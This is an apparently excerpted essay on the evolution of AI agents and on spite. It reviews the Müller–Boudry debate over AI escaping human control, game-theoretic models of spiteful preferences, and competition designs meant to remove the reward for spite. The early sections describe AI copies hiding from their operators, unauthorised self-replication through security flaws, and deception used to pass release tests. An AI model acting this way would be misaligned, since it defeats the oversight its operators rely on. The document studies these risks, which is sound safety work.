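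In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They thought breeding could also go wrong, because developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, unlike the milk production that farmers select for in cows.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their argument from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in a thousand copies of an AI hides from its operators, and each purge deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders. The hiders make up about 5% of the survivors after one purge and 71% after two.

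Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues had also argued that when anyone can copy and modify a model, selection looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replied that it is still breeding, just as dog breeding is when thousands of breeders work independently. He agreed that AI reproducing in the wild would be hard to eradicate, but expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

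The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals without understanding their genes. He added that a language model's apparent deception doesn't serve the model's own interests, because its spread doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. That last claim is too strong if deception helps a model pass the tests that decide its release.

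Both sides agree that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it could happen. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system can evolve enough to need controls.

People may also fail to keep up the effort that domestication requires. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people have to make an effort to direct their support towards AI that helps humans. When everyone shares the benefit, selection favours people who leave that effort to others.

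### Four differences between selection and gradient training

An AI can acquire spite from selection between agents or from its own training. Four features of the process affect how likely this is:

| | Selection of whole agents | Gradient training of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative or absolute success** | Usually relative, because places are limited, which favours spite | Absolute unless the reward depends on beating others, which discourages spite |
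| **Number of rivals** | Fewer rivals favour spite | Matters only if the reward compares agents |
| **Who meets whom** | Spite gains if agents compete for places with those they meet | Spite gains if opponents react to it by giving way |
| **Whether copies recognise each other** | Helps copies to attack only outsiders, which favours spite | No direct effect unless the reward counts the success of copies |

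Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 10. If the agent is rewarded for its own score, gradient training makes this action rarer, regardless of the rival's loss. If it is rewarded for its lead over the rival, the action earns 9 points, and training makes it more common.

Selection on relative success favours the attack if the agent has fewer than ten rivals, according to the rule for small populations. Even among 1,000 agents, it favours the attack if a copy of the winner replaces the loser after every match, because each agent then effectively has one rival.

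Spite can be an advantage even among many rivals if spiteful agents recognise and spare each other. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are copies of a spiteful one, and each makes one attack that takes 1 point from itself and 10 from its victim. If they choose victims at random, they do worse than the other agents, because each loses 1 point by attacking and is attacked almost as often as everyone else. If they spare each other, the other 80 agents lose an average of 2.5 points each, while the attackers lose only 1. With these numbers, spite is an advantage only when there are at least ten copies, so a lone spiteful newcomer still fails.

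Selection can produce that many copies quickly. In the simulated market where tokens cost money, Pilgrim and colleagues found that an average of 93% of agents descended from a single founder after 25 rounds. But by then, few outsiders remain to attack.

Training can also create spiteful preferences even when agents aren't competing for places. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, note that a model trained to imitate people may learn to take revenge even when revenge doesn't help it. Agents trained together may also learn to cooperate under the threat of extreme punishment. If no agent defects, the threat is never carried out, so training never makes it less severe.

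### When selection shapes what agents learn to want

Some methods, such as population-based training, combine gradient training of each agent with selection, which periodically replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues used this method to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from an internal reward, which assigned values to events such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent. Selection favoured agents that won, and their copies inherited those values with small changes.

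An agent that values tagging opponents may win more often, so selection can spread that value. Gradient training then teaches the agent's copies to tag opponents as an end in itself, perhaps even when tagging no longer helps them win. Jaderberg and colleagues' method shows how selection for winning could turn a useful tactic into a spiteful preference, though they were not testing for spite.

The same method can favour cooperation if selection acts on groups. Also in 2019, Wang and colleagues evolved internal rewards that could depend on other players' success. Their agents played games in groups of five, where they could overuse a resource or neglect shared work. Cooperation evolved when all the members of a group used the same internal reward and selection of that reward depended on the group's results, but not when groups formed at random and each agent had its own evolving reward.

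### Why a spiteful preference can pay

Selection on preferences can give different results from selection on actions, because other agents may respond to what an agent wants. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. Production is free, and each firm knows the other's preferences. A spiteful firm tries to maximise its own profit minus a third of its rival's. The firms then earn:

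| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither is spiteful** | 16 | 16 |
| **Only firm 1 is spiteful** | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| **Both are spiteful** | 13.5 | 13.5 |

A spiteful firm floods the market to hurt its rival. A rival that cares only about profit expects this and produces less, which leaves the spiteful firm better off. The firm's behaviour is therefore selfish in its effect, even though the preference behind it is spiteful. This advantage lets spite spread, but once both firms are spiteful, each earns less than at the start.

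This is a case of a game that DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analysed in 2022. Players choose amounts a and b, and the first earns a(m + κb − a), where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much one player's activity helps or harms the other. Earlier work had found that the stable weight on the other player's payoff is

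κ/(2 − κ)

For the two firms, κ is −1, so the stable weight is −1/3. If κ is 0.5, a player's activity helps the other player, and the stable weight is +1/3, which is altruism.

The spiteful firm loses its advantage if its rival ignores its preferences. Against a firm that always makes 4 units, a spiteful firm makes 4.67 and earns 15.6, less than the 16 it would earn by making 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that when players can commit to a fixed action in this way, preferences such as spite are no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best response to each opponent also reduces a player's payoff, even slightly, the only stable strategy is the fixed action that a self-interested player would choose.

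The result changed again when agents faced several games. An action that suits one game may be wrong for another, so an agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate rule for each game, while a single preference can guide an agent in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two games and were penalised for each separate rule. When the penalty was high enough, agents with a general preference took over. In some simulations the penalty was 0.002 per rule, about 1% of what self-interested players would earn from each other in a game with κ = −0.5.

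Whether the preference was altruistic or spiteful depended on the mix of games. When κ was −0.5 in half the games and +0.5 in the other half, mild altruism evolved. When one game was strongly harmful (κ = −0.75) and the other slightly helpful (κ = 0.05), spite reached nearly full strength once the harmful game made up about 10% of play. A small share of hostile tasks in training might therefore affect how an agent treats others everywhere.

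DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the result could apply to AI, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules and developers often penalise complex ones. But their model assumes that agents know each other's preferences, and real agents may have reasons to hide or fake them.

Recognising each other can make copies more dangerous to outsiders, but it could also undermine this kind of spite by making them kinder to each other. Suppose mutant firms behave like spiteful ones towards everyone except each other. When two mutants meet, each makes only 3 units and earns 18 instead of 13.5. This "secret handshake" would let them replace the spiteful firms. However, DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that recognising the right partners takes a more complex strategy. If complexity lowers fitness, rare mutants are at a disadvantage before they have any partners to recognise.

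### Removing the reward for spite

Macé and colleagues propose that developers select agents on absolute rather than relative performance, for example by keeping every agent that scores above a fixed threshold. An agent that gave up a point to harm another would then gain no advantage and would move closer to elimination. But a developer with room for only ten agents still has to compare them to choose the best ten, and competitions usually rank their entrants.

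The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a way to keep a competition's ranking without rewarding spite in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. The organisers divide the agents into two groups. Each agent plays only members of the other group and competes for rank only with members of its own.

Suppose four agents normally earn 10 points each per match, and agent A can pay 1 point per match to take 10 from its opponent. In the two-group tournament, A and B form one group and C and D the other. The total scores are:

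| | Everyone plays everyone, no attacks | Everyone plays everyone, A attacks | Two groups, no attacks | Two groups, A attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| **B** | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **C** | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **D** | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

A wins the ordinary tournament by attacking everyone. In the two-group tournament, it does even more damage to C and D relative to their scores, but finishes behind B, its only rival.

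The two-group design gives less information about each agent, because with 40 entrants each faces 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive for spite can return if observers combine the two rankings to find an overall winner, or if a developer copies the highest scorers from both groups. The design also assumes that one match doesn't affect the next. If A could disable C before C played B, B would score 10 fewer points and A would win its group.

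Spite is usually less advantageous in large tournaments, but Oesterheld points out that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, each gains by harming the other, no matter how many agents take part.

Developers can also change what agents learn from. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing games that one side can win only if the other loses with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of human examples. Developers could also reward agents for benefiting others, but a small reward may not be enough. If an agent's reward is its lead over its opponent, giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 10 still raises that reward unless the designers add at least 90% of the opponent's score back to it.

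These changes might not last in an AI whose training goes wrong in other ways. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent is likely to protect them once it has them, but they are unsure whether developers can predict how habits learned early in training will affect an agent's final goals.

### Would less spiteful agents be easier to exploit?

An agent that others know to be vengeful may get better treatment. In the example of the two firms, each earns 13.5 if both are spiteful. If one stops being spiteful, its profit falls to 13.0 and its rival's rises to 17.3. Removing spite from a well-behaved AI could therefore help a worse-behaved one.

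Macé and colleagues reply that this happens only if the rival notices the change and responds to it. The rival may not respond if it cannot see the other agent's preferences or has already committed to a course of action. If the spiteful rival is committed to making 4.5 units, a firm that gives up its spite cuts production from 4.5 units to 3.75, and its profit rises from 13.5 to 14.1.

They also expect these measures to matter most when an AI doesn't have the goals its developers intended. People may lose little if others exploit such an AI. Macé and colleagues still think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

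An agent can also deter attacks without wanting to hurt anyone, if it punishes only when this prevents further harm. Developers would need to distinguish such an agent from one that enjoys revenge, even though both may punish the same offence in the same way. Macé and colleagues say good tests for this still have to be developed.
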